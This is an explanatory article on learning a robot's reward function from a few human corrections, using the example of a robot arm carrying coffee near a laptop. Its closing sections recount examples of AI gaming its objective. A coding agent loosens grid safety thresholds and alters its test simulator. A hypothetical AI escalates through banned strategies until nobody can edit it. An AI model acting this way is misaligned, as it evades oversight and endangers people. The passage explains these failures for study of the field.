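# Overfitting a Learned Reward Function to a Few Human Corrections

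## What does it mean to infer a reward from corrections, and to overfit it?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine estimates what people want it to do from their behaviour. It estimates a *reward function*, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. The machine can then search for the behaviour with the highest score. The evidence can come from examples people give, choices they make between two options, or moments when they step in and change something.

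A *correction* is evidence of the last kind. Someone watches a machine at work, dislikes what it is doing and changes it, by pushing a robot's arm aside, editing a draft or giving an instruction in words. Corrections are attractive as data because people make them without being asked to teach, but there are usually very few. Someone who has pushed an arm three times has supplied three pieces of evidence about all her preferences for the task, and the machine still has to act in rooms where nobody has ever pushed it. Its reward function can agree with all three pushes and still be badly wrong in the next room, which is roughly what overfitting means here.

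### A robot arm and a cup of coffee

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table. There is a laptop on the table and a person sitting nearby. The robot's user may care how far the cup stays from the laptop, how far it stays from people, how high above the table it travels, and whether it stays upright.

Roboticists have used versions of this task for years. *Sources of human feedback*, a set of lecture slides by Bajcsy, describes a study in which ten participants worked with a robot arm on three household tasks: keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table, and not going over the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a coffee task whose relevant features are the four above.

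A *trajectory*, written $\xi$, is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one piece of behaviour. (For the coffee arm a list of positions will do; Merker and colleagues use 21 of them per trajectory.) A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour on which the reward may depend. The choice of measurement matters more than one might expect. In that simulation the distance to the laptop is horizontal distance only, so a cup directly above the keyboard counts as being at distance zero however high the arm lifts it. Adding up each feature along the trajectory gives a short list of numbers, $\phi(\xi)$, and the usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

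$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi) = w_{\text{laptop}}\,\phi_{\text{laptop}} + w_{\text{people}}\,\phi_{\text{people}} + w_{\text{height}}\,\phi_{\text{height}} + w_{\text{upright}}\,\phi_{\text{upright}}$$

Each weight represents how much the person cares about a feature and whether they want more or less of it. Someone who wants the cup low has a negative weight on height. Doubling all the weights doesn't change how trajectories rank, so planning depends on the weights' proportions.

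The robot can compute $\phi$ but has to estimate $w$. It plans by choosing the trajectory that scores highest under its current estimate.

### From a push to a probability

Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance. The arm may yield while the person is touching it, but it returns to the planned path as soon as she lets go, regardless of the laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that this wastes information. If the person pushed on purpose, the plan was wrong, and since the plan came from a guess about $w$, that guess was probably wrong too.

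A push happens at one instant, while the reward scores whole trajectories, so the robot first has to turn the push into a trajectory. Losey and colleagues do this by spreading the force smoothly over the neighbouring points of the path, keeping the start and the end where they were. The robot now has two trajectories to compare, its own plan $\xi_R$ and the corrected version $\xi_H$. The difference between their features is

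$$\Delta\phi = \phi(\xi_H) - \phi(\xi_R).$$

If people never slipped, the correction would simply mean that $w \cdot \Delta\phi$ is positive: the corrected trajectory scores higher. People do slip, especially when wrestling with an arm that has seven joints. The standard remedy is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always. With two options on the table, the plan and its corrected version, the model gives

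$$P(\xi_H \text{ preferred to } \xi_R \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_H)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_H)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_R)}} = \sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta\phi), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*. It sets how reliably the person's input follows the reward.

Suppose a push moves the cup away from the laptop and tips it slightly on the way, so that $\Delta\phi$ is $+0.5$ for laptop distance, $-0.1$ for uprightness and zero for the other two features. A candidate $w$ with 0.6 on laptop distance and 0.5 on uprightness gives $w \cdot \Delta\phi = 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$. The probability of this correction is then $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, with $\beta = 4$, and over 99% with $\beta = 20$. With $\beta = 0$ it is 50% whatever $w$ is, so the push carries no information about $w$. The weight on distance to people doesn't affect the probability for any $\beta$,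 because the push didn't change that distance.

The Boltzmann rule is a common model of human choice in psychology and economics, which is some reason to use it here. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also derive it from a constraint on how well the person chooses. Among all the ways of choosing whose average result falls a fixed amount short of the best, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. Neither the rule's common use nor this derivation shows that people pushing a robot arm behave this way, and the designer often picks $\beta$.

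### The posterior and the point estimate

One correction gives a probability for each candidate $w$. To combine several, the robot uses Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior $P(w)$, its distribution over weights before anyone has touched it, and multiplies in one factor per correction:

$$P(w \mid \text{corrections}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta\phi_i).$$

The result is the *posterior*, the learner's probability distribution over reward functions after seeing the corrections. The product form assumes that the corrections are independent given $w$, which is doubtful when someone pushes twice in a row to fix one thing.

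The posterior records what the robot has learned and also how much it hasn't. It is awkward to compute, however. Losey and colleagues needed an answer within milliseconds to seconds, for weights that vary continuously, so they kept only the most probable $w$. A single reward function kept in place of the whole posterior is a *point estimate*. Under their approximations it has a very simple update, with $\alpha$ as a step size:

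$$\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

The update adds weight to whatever the correction increased and removes weight from whatever it decreased. In the example above, the accidental tilt slightly lowers the weight on keeping the cup upright. Jeon and colleagues report that shortcuts like this are normal in reward learning because the full calculation is often intractable.

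*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) shows what a robot loses by keeping only a point estimate of the reward. Suppose a user pushes a robot arm carrying a cup away from her laptop. The table happens to be near the laptop, so the corrected path avoids both. A robot with only a point estimate learns to avoid both and doesn't register that it has weaker evidence about the table, which the user may have wanted the cup to pass over. A robot that also tracks its uncertainty is confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. The two robots can have the same best guess, but only the second has a reason to ask the user or be careful.

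A full posterior can still overfit, because it is only as good as its prior and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too high, an accidental bump counts as a deliberate correction.

### How corrections differ from demonstrations and comparisons

Most older work on reward learning uses demonstrations, in which the person performs the whole task herself, or comparisons, in which the robot shows her two trajectories and asks which she prefers. Jeon and colleagues fit these and corrections into one scheme, *reward-rational choice*, which treats every human input as a choice from a set of options, made approximately as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts. Once we specify the options and the robot trajectory each one corresponds to, we can use Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the person's choice.

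| Input | Options the person chose from | What follows if she never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen one scores at least as high as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have performed | Hers scores at least as high as all of them |
| Correction, as a choice among pushes | Every push she could have given | The result scores at least as high as the result of any other push |
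| Correction, as an improvement | The robot's plan and her corrected version | Her version scores at least as high as the plan |

Corrections appear twice because researchers interpret them in two ways. The formula $\sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta\phi)$ belongs to the last row, where a push away from the laptop is evidence only that the corrected distance is better than the planned one. If the person is instead assumed to choose among all possible pushes, the same push is also evidence against pushing harder, because she could have moved the cup another ten centimetres and didn't. That inference is sometimes right, but she may have stopped because she was tired, the arm was stiff, or moving the cup farther didn't seem worth the effort.

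The weaker reading seems safer. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a corrected path may be just an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do from that point, and no guide to what the person would have liked best. Losey and O'Malley start from the same idea, that a correction is a noisy improvement that may be far from optimal. Yet the learning rule they build assumes that the person was aiming for the best trajectory and missed by a random error, which they acknowledge is analogous to learning from demonstrations. The stronger assumption is mathematically convenient, which is presumably why researchers keep making it.

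Corrections are also local. They start from what the robot was already doing, so they only provide evidence about things that changing that behaviour would affect. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal, preferably without crossing a rug or getting it dirty. A demonstration is evidence that reaching the goal is good, since the person could have walked somewhere else, but a correction is not, because every path it could produce ends at the goal. Similarly, if the coffee arm's plan never came near a person, nobody had reason to push the cup away from one.

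When a robot asks for a comparison, it can choose two trajectories that differ in exactly the feature it is unsure about, whereas a person making a correction chooses when to step in and what to correct. The advantage of corrections is that she steps in over things that actually bother her, and Wang found that the robot's behaviour just before an intervention helps predict when people will intervene. But the data don't include things that would have bothered her in a different room.

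### Overfitting and its neighbours

Four terms for what can go wrong here are easy to confuse, partly because three of them end in the same word.

An inferred reward *overfits* when it fits the observed corrections but does not generalize to situations they did not cover. The robot's reward ranks every corrected path at the kitchen table above the path it replaced, but at a different table it leads the robot to move the cup across somebody's lap. In statistics, overfitting usually suggests that a model has absorbed the noise in its data. An inferred reward can also absorb noise in corrections, such as the accidental tilt, but it can overfit even clean corrections if they come from too few situations. *FLoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting reward functions from few human preferences, uses the word similarly, for a reward fitted to only part of the range of situations.

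Human input *underspecifies* a feature if the feature matters to the person but the input carries little information about it. Every push moved the cup away from the laptop and none changed its distance to people, so the pushes fit someone who hates hot coffee near her face just as well as someone who doesn't mind. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes this precise for demonstrations by replacing the single $\beta$ with one for each feature, which represents how much care the person took over that feature. When a feature's $\beta$ is close to zero, the data are almost equally likely whatever the feature's weight, so the data alone cannot distinguish "she doesn't care" from "she wasn't attending to it".

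*Overspecification* means that the learner fixes the reward more precisely, or in more detail, than the corrections justify. For example, after one push away from the laptop, the robot settles on a reward in which one centimetre of distance from the laptop is worth exactly two centimetres of height, although the push did not establish that ratio. The easiest way to overspecify is to keep a point estimate and discard the uncertainty around it.

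*Misspecification* means that no reward function the learner can represent matches the person's preferences, or that the learner's model of how people give input is wrong. As an example of the first kind, the owner minds coffee near the laptop only while the lid is open, but none of the four features records whether the lid is open. For the second kind, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that were wrong about which options the person was choosing from. The damage ranged from severe to none, depending on the mistake.

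These can occur separately. If corrections leave the weight on distance to people underspecified, a robot may keep a wide posterior over that weight, and then it has not overspecified anything. Another robot may choose a value without evidence and happen to be right, in which case it has overspecified without overfitting. More corrections fix underspecification if they provide information about the neglected feature, but they don't fix misspecification, because they can't give the robot a way to represent something it lacks a feature for, such as the laptop's lid.

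Other literature uses these terms differently. "Overspecification" has no settled meaning. Meyer (1985), writing about software requirements, used it for text that describes a possible solution instead of the problem. In regression, Penn State's *Model Building*, a statistics course, calls an equation "overspecified" if it has redundant predictors and "underspecified" if it lacks an important one, which is closer to misspecification as defined above. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports that language models drafting engineering requirements tend to "overspecify" by adding expectations nobody asked for. That use is the closest to the sense defined here, though it concerns written requirements and not an inferred reward. "Misspecification" also has another meaning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studies proxy rewards that differ from the true one, for instance by giving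 the right considerations the wrong relative importance. A learner that gets its weights wrong from too few pushes has a misspecified reward in that sense, but not in the sense used here, as long as the right weights were among those it could have learned.

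## Why do a few corrections fail to settle the reward?

Even if the coffee arm measures the right features, has the right $\beta$ and belongs to someone who never pushes it by accident, it may be unable to work out her reward, because several rewards can make the same corrections equally likely. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would single it out. Rewards usually aren't identifiable, and even if they were, a handful of pushes would be far too little data.

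### Many rewards fit the same choices

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to recover a reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. They encountered a problem they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The most extreme example is the reward that scores everything zero, under which any behaviour is optimal. From the rewards that fit, they picked one under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This produces an answer, but the choice among those rewards comes from the tie-breaking rule. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out, tracing the observation back to Russell in 1998.

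Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards matter. If a reward $R'$ fits the data exactly as well as the person's real reward $R^*$, and a robot that plans with $R'$ does what it would have done with $R^*$, nobody needs to tell the two apart.

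They then prove, for several kinds of data, what would remain undetermined about the reward even with an unlimited amount of that data. The kind most similar to corrections is a noisy comparison between two whole trajectories, where the noise follows the Boltzmann-rational model. The noise is useful because, under this model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how close they are. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the options, which isn't enough for planning when outcomes are partly random.

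Even so, a reward that fits unlimited noisy comparisons can differ from the real one in two ways. One is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, equal for all starting states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In effect, the arm gets a bonus when the cup enters the middle of the table and loses it when the cup leaves. The additions cancel along the way, so every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount and the robot plans exactly as before.

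The other difference concerns moves that the robot cannot reach from any of its starting positions. Nobody compares trajectories that contain these moves, so their rewards can be anything. That is also harmless until a change, such as rearranged furniture, makes the moves reachable. Skalse and colleagues find that for most kinds of data the ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot plans in the environment where it learned. If the reachable states in a new environment are very different, there is no guarantee, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies, such as the coffee arm's prior.

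Smaller changes in the environment can matter when a robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose that setting a cup down on a wooden table succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a spill. If the reward depends on the outcome, the person's choice to set the cup down is evidence only about the average reward. That average is 0 if both outcomes score 0, but also if success scores +1 and a spill scores −9. On a slippery table where half the attempts end in a spill, the first pair of scores still averages 0, but the second averages −4. Other pairs that average 0 on the wooden table can average any number on the slippery one. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. Comparisons of finished trajectories avoid this particular problem because they show which outcome occurred.

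These results apply to unlimited data, and the paper leaves open how much a small data set settles. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, geometry gives part of the answer. A correction affects the posterior only through $w \cdot \Delta\phi$, so adding to $w$ any vector perpendicular to $\Delta\phi$ leaves the correction equally likely. Three corrections can therefore constrain at most three directions. The coffee arm has four weights, so after three pushes the weights can still change along at least one direction without making any of the pushes less likely. There are often more such directions, because pushes at one table tend to move the same features together.

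The argument so far assumes that the person already knows what she wants. Someone with a new robot may still be finding out how near her keyboard she can tolerate a cup. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches a person learn. If the observer can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, it can find the best action by copying what she did last. But it cannot count on recovering the reward, because for any inference algorithm there is some learner on whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. This makes sense, since a person who has found the best option can stop trying the others, and then her choices don't show how much worse they were. If she instead chooses Boltzmann-rationally and her own estimates converge, an observer can provably recover the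 rewards from how often she picks each option.

### The laptop beside the person

The geometry is easiest to see with two features, distance from the laptop and distance from a person, in that order. Suppose the laptop is right beside the person, so any push that moves the cup one unit away from the laptop also moves it one unit away from her. Ignoring height and tilt, every correction then has $\Delta\phi = (1, 1)$. The robot considers three rewards: only the laptop matters, $w = (1, 0)$; only the person matters, $w = (0, 1)$; or both do, $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Suppose past users mostly worried about electronics, so the prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and let $\beta = 2$.

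All three rewards give $w \cdot \Delta\phi = 1$, so they give the correction the same probability, $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by 0.881 and then divides by the total, which is also 0.881. The posterior therefore stays equal to the prior (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2), whether there are one, three or three hundred pushes.

The robot does learn something from the pushes. A fourth candidate, $w = (0, 0)$, under which neither feature matters, gives each push a probability of only 0.5. Each push therefore shifts the odds against it by a factor of $0.881/0.5 = 1.76$, and three pushes shift them by about 5.5. The robot becomes surer that something at that end of the table matters, but gets no closer to knowing what. Its reward would also pass a check against the corrections, because "laptop only" ranks every corrected path above the path it replaced.

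Now the person moves to the other side of the table, and the arm has to carry the cup between her and the laptop. One available path is one unit farther from the laptop than the middle path, but three units closer to the person. Relative to the middle path, it scores +1 under "laptop only", −3 under "person only" and −1 under "both".

A robot that kept only the most probable reward takes the path. It would do so even if the loss were thirty units, because its reward has no term for her. Yet the posterior it discarded gave a 40% chance that this path is worse than the middle one. Weighting the three scores by the posterior gives $0.6 - 0.6 - 0.2 = -0.2$, so here a robot that kept the full posterior would have carried the cup along the middle path, although planning with a full posterior has its own difficulties.

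Suppose the person then pushes the cup away from herself without changing its distance to the laptop. That correction has $\Delta\phi = (0, 1)$, and the three rewards now give it different probabilities. "Laptop only" gives it 0.5, "person only" 0.881, and "both" $\sigma(1) = 0.731$.

| Reward | Prior | After any number of (1, 1) pushes | After one (0, 1) push | After two (0, 1) pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
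| Laptop only | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.482 | 0.364 |
| Person only | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.283 | 0.377 |
| Both | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.259 |

One push in the right place shifts the odds more than three hundred in the wrong place, but it isn't enough to change the point estimate. The prior favoured "laptop only" over "person only" by 3 to 1, and each push in the right place multiplies the odds of "person only" by 1.76. Changing the estimate therefore takes two pushes, since $1.76^2$ is just over 3.

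After the second push, "person only" moves ahead by about one percentage point, and a robot that keeps only the most probable candidate switches from ignoring the person to ignoring the laptop. Yet the probabilities it discarded still give a $0.364 + 0.259$, or 62%, chance that the laptop matters. Even that figure is doubtful, because it has fallen from 80% without a single push that was about the laptop. Every candidate's weights add up to 1, so more weight for the person means less for the laptop. This tradeoff comes from the designer's list of candidates, and nothing the user did justifies it.

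### Committing too early

A real arm has continuous weights and no tidy list of three. The rule from the previous section, $\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$, avoids the list. Losey and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule with an approximation that makes the log-probability of a correction simply $w \cdot \Delta\phi$, plus terms that don't involve $w$. Their prior is a normal distribution with variance $\alpha$ around the starting weights $\hat{w}_0$. The most probable weights then maximise

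$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Delta\phi_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert w - \hat{w}_0 \rVert^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{w} = \hat{w}_0 + \alpha \sum_i \Delta\phi_i$. So the step size is really a statement about how far the designer expects the true weights to be from the starting ones.

If the weights start at $(0, 0)$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, the three shared pushes move them to $(0.3, 0.3)$. This result corresponds to "both, equally", which had a low probability under the three-way prior. The robot would reach it for any user, because the rule changes the weight of every feature that moved. If the weights had started at $(0.2, 0)$, they would have ended at $(0.5, 0.3)$. The corrections don't constrain the gap between the two weights, so it stays at its starting value.

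This spreading is partly desirable. Someone who pushes the arm away from one obstacle would like it to avoid the next one too, which Losey and colleagues give as a reason for learning a reward instead of just editing the path. But the rule also learns from accidents, like the slight tilt in the earlier push. These accidents may well not be random. Pushing a jointed arm from the side could tip the cup the same way every time, and then the error would grow with every correction, whereas random errors would tend to cancel over many pushes. Losey and colleagues call learning from such accidents unintended learning, and respond by restricting each update to one feature.

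The rule also moves the weights by the same amount whether or not the robot could have predicted the correction.

Someone who distrusts priors might prefer *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the $w$ that makes the observed corrections most probable. With few corrections this breaks down. Take a single feature and $n$ corrections that each increase it by one unit. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(w) = n \ln \sigma(\beta w), \qquad \ell'(w) = n\beta\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta w)\bigr) > 0 \ \text{ for every finite } w.$$

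A larger weight always fits the corrections better, so there is no best weight. Software still returns a number because the optimiser has to stop eventually, and that number depends largely on when it stopped.

With several features too, if some $w$ makes $w \cdot \Delta\phi_i$ positive for every correction, doubling that $w$ makes every correction more probable. Such a $w$ almost always exists when there are few corrections. If there are no more corrections than features, and no $\Delta\phi_i$ is a linear combination of the others, then some $w$ gives $w \cdot \Delta\phi_i = 1$ for all $i$, even if the person pushed at random. Perfect agreement with three or four corrections is therefore very weak evidence that a four-feature reward is right.

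A weight that keeps growing causes problems when the reward also contains terms with fixed weights, such as a penalty on path length. If the weight on distance from the laptop is large enough, the arm will take a very long detour to stay one more millimetre away from it.

A prior keeps the weight from growing without limit. With three unit corrections, $\beta = 1$ and a standard normal prior on $w$, the most probable weight satisfies $w = 3\,(1 - \sigma(w))$, which gives $w \approx 0.88$. At that weight, the model gives a correction like these a probability of about 71%. But the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the weight to about 4.2 and the probability to nearly 99%. The update rule above, started at zero with $\alpha = 1$ so that it encodes the same standard normal prior, gives 3, because its approximation counts a correction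 in full even when the current weight already makes it likely. A normal curve fitted at the 0.88 peak has a standard deviation of 0.79, so even three corrections that agree perfectly leave an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate.

### Corrections are a biased sample

A person corrects the arm only if she is watching, notices a problem, decides that it is worth the trouble and gets to the arm in time. The data will therefore overrepresent problems that bother her a great deal, that she can see, and that she can fix with one push. The product of factors in Bayes' rule has one factor for each correction and none for the hours when nobody touched the arm.

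How strongly silence suggests approval depends on how reliably she steps in when she minds. Let $q$ be the chance that she steps in when the cup passes too close to a person, given that she minds. Assuming she never steps in over something she doesn't mind, each quiet pass multiplies the odds that she minds by $1 - q$. The prior in the example gave a 0.4 probability that she minds. Three quiet passes cut that to less than 0.1% if $q = 0.9$, but only to about 25% if $q = 0.2$. The robot would therefore waste evidence by ignoring silence when she is attentive, but it would be reckless to count silence in full when she is looking at her phone. It can't tell indifference from inattention by silence alone, so it has to get $q$ from another source.

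*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it fitted shapes into coloured holes, covering 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. The researchers deliberately made some of the arm's targets slightly wrong and in other cases sent it to the wrong colour. Participants could grab the arm at any time, but many waited until the motion was nearly over, when a correction carries less information because most of the task is done.

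They also trained a model to predict whether and when people would intervene. A version with seven measures of the robot's motion, such as how directly it headed for the goal and how smoothly it moved, did better than a version with only the Boltzmann measure of path efficiency. Efficiency mattered, but it didn't fully explain when people intervened. Their earlier analysis of the study found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. So the number of corrections a robot receives depends partly on how it moves and how competent it seems, regardless of what it is doing wrong. These participants also believed that the robot was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success, so they were probably more diligent than someone using a robot at home.

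Corrections also depend on one another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves that arm the right way but squeezes or stretches the bag, and her next push, on the other arm, restores its shape. A robot that treats the pushes as independent takes the first one as evidence that she doesn't care about the bag.

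Their alternative scores a whole sequence of pushes. It adds up the reward of every intermediate trajectory, with less weight on the older ones, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares this score with that of the best sequence of the same length that someone with that reward could have given. A reward becomes less probable if her pushes look wasteful or self-defeating under it.

Nine participants each corrected the robot in five episodes, and the robot had to pick the right reward out of three. It was right 82% of the time when it scored the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it looked only at the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is about what guessing would achieve. In some episodes, the independent learner at first favoured the right reward but moved away from it as more corrections came in. However, the sample was small, and Li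 and colleagues chose a task in which no single push can fix everything and told the participants which preferences to convey. In an easier simulated task with one robot, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the whole sequence.

Dependence between corrections matters even for the coffee arm. Suppose the two $(0, 1)$ pushes in the table came a second apart because the first hadn't moved the cup far enough. Counting them as two pieces of evidence makes "person only" the leading reward, while counting them as one leaves "laptop only" in the lead. A robot that keeps only a point estimate will therefore ignore either the laptop or the person, depending on whether its software counts the pushes as one correction or two.

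### What the moment of intervention adds

A person's decision to step in may bias the data, but it is also informative. Wang and colleagues describe work by Spencer and others that treats the robot's behaviour as tolerable before the intervention and intolerable at the moment of it. In their own analysis, they used the timing of corrections to infer where a person wanted the arm to go. Adding timing improved the inference when it was otherwise based only on where the person grabbed the gripper and which way she first moved it, except once the very latest corrections were included. When the inference also used where she let go, timing added nothing, because people let go very close to the goal.

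So timing can make up for missing information about location, but it won't always show which of two reasons prompted a push. If the laptop is right beside the person, the cup gets too close to both at the same moment, and a correction then fits all three rewards equally well.

Wang and Fitzgerald used the same recordings to train a small neural network to assign a value to each moment. They kept the 876 corrections from the 120 users that began in the first 90% of the planned motion, and turned each into pairs of better and worse behaviour. Pairs from after the intervention ranked the corrected path above the robot's planned path, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. Pairs from before the intervention relied on a guess about how the person judged the robot's behaviour. One guess was that it looked worse and worse to her until she acted, and the other was that it looked better for a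 while and then deteriorated.

They tested the values on two tasks. One was to infer the goal, with a score (KL divergence) that is zero when the inferred distribution over goal positions matches the target exactly. The other was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. These are averages from the runs they used to choose settings, and lower is better in both columns:

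| What the pairs assume | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path beats planned path as a whole | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Corrected path beats planned path point by point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Value falls steadily until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Value rises, then drops | 0.239 | 1.109 |

People's actions after stepping in best revealed their goal, while events beforehand best predicted when they would step in. Comparing whole paths, as the formula $\sigma(\beta\, w \cdot \Delta\phi)$ does with a correction, was the worst way to infer the goal, and its results varied a lot between runs. Replacing the network with a weighted sum of features also made goal inference much worse, with a result of 1.574 instead of 0.073 for the point-by-point pairs.

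In the final comparison, Wang and Fitzgerald added a model that combines the point-by-point pairs with the steady fall. It did well on both tasks, and also did well on people whose corrections it had not trained on. But it was not significantly better than the steady fall alone on either task, which suggests that much of the information was available before anyone touched the arm.

It is less clear how much of this would help a robot that has to discover a reward itself. The researchers supplied the true goal of each motion during training, and the forecasts used it too, but the coffee arm has nobody to supply its goal. Each trial also had only one goal position and no competing preferences. No robot has yet acted on the learned values, so it is still unknown whether they would lead to fewer corrections.

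## How can behaviour satisfy every correction and still be unwanted?

An error in a learned reward does no harm until the robot acts on it. A robot that moved at random would seldom produce the behaviour for which its reward is most wrong, but a robot that plans searches for the trajectory with the highest learned score. A trajectory can score highly because the person would like it or because the reward overrates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. Corrections tend to remove overrated behaviour that people have already seen, so the remaining errors are mostly in situations no correction covered.

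A robot is also more likely to choose an unwanted path when its planner compares more options. Suppose the learned reward overrates one path in a thousand so badly that it scores each of them above every path the person would like. A planner that compares ten random paths has a 1% chance of finding one of these overrated paths. With 1,000 paths the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%, even though the reward is just as accurate. In the laptop-and-person example, the error stayed hidden until the person changed seats, but a planner that compares enough paths can find an error even when nothing in the room has changed.

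### Banning one strategy at a time

People who see a machine do something bad usually forbid it. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, this tends to produce a slightly different version of the same behaviour. If option $X$ scores highest and the designers add a penalty that covers $X$, the highest-scoring option left may be $X'$, the one most like $X$ that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose the coffee arm's reward is highest for a path 10 cm from the person's face and falls smoothly as the path gets farther away. If she bans every path closer than 30 cm, the highest-scoring path left passes at exactly 30 cm, even if she would have preferred a metre.

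In Arbital's example, an AI has the goal of making humans happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's garbage. As its options expand, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on their list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The programmers penalise each in turn. After the last penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and looks fixed. Later it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. Its good behaviour after the last penalty showed only how it would act with the options it had at the time.

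The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking one result leaves the criterion in place. Second, the domain must be complex enough that nobody can list all the neighbours of the banned option. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because one can check every square and be certain that none is a disguised version of the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody could list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because winning is exactly defined.

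A commenter on the article, addressed there as Paul, doubted that reasonable people would build a system to "maximise X, except for these bad versions of X", because the design looks doomed from the start. The article's author replied that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space. The coffee arm does maximise something, though its reward comes from data and its domain is fairly narrow. So part of the argument applies to the arm, and how much depends on how the arm uses a correction.

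Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a designer would have to supply before a very capable system could safely maximise a reward. They accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

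Their theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the learned reward $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $v$ is slightly above the average performance of a system that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. The second factor measures how far apart $V$ and $v$ are. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the largest of these chances. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to cover roughly $1/p$ outcomes rather than identify a single good one. With $V = 0.5$ and $v = 0.01$, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, and an answer to "which of these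 two do you prefer?" supplies at most one bit.

The strength of the result, however, depends on how broadly the learner generalises. The theorem assumes that every outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so the system learns nothing about a broken blue vase from learning that a broken white one is bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number would stay enormous because outcomes in the same group should be about equally hard to reach. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "No vase gets broken" is a group of outcomes that a cleaning robot can reach in almost any room, so its $p$ is close to 1, and with the other numbers unchanged the bound would fall to a few bits.

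### Vases of every colour

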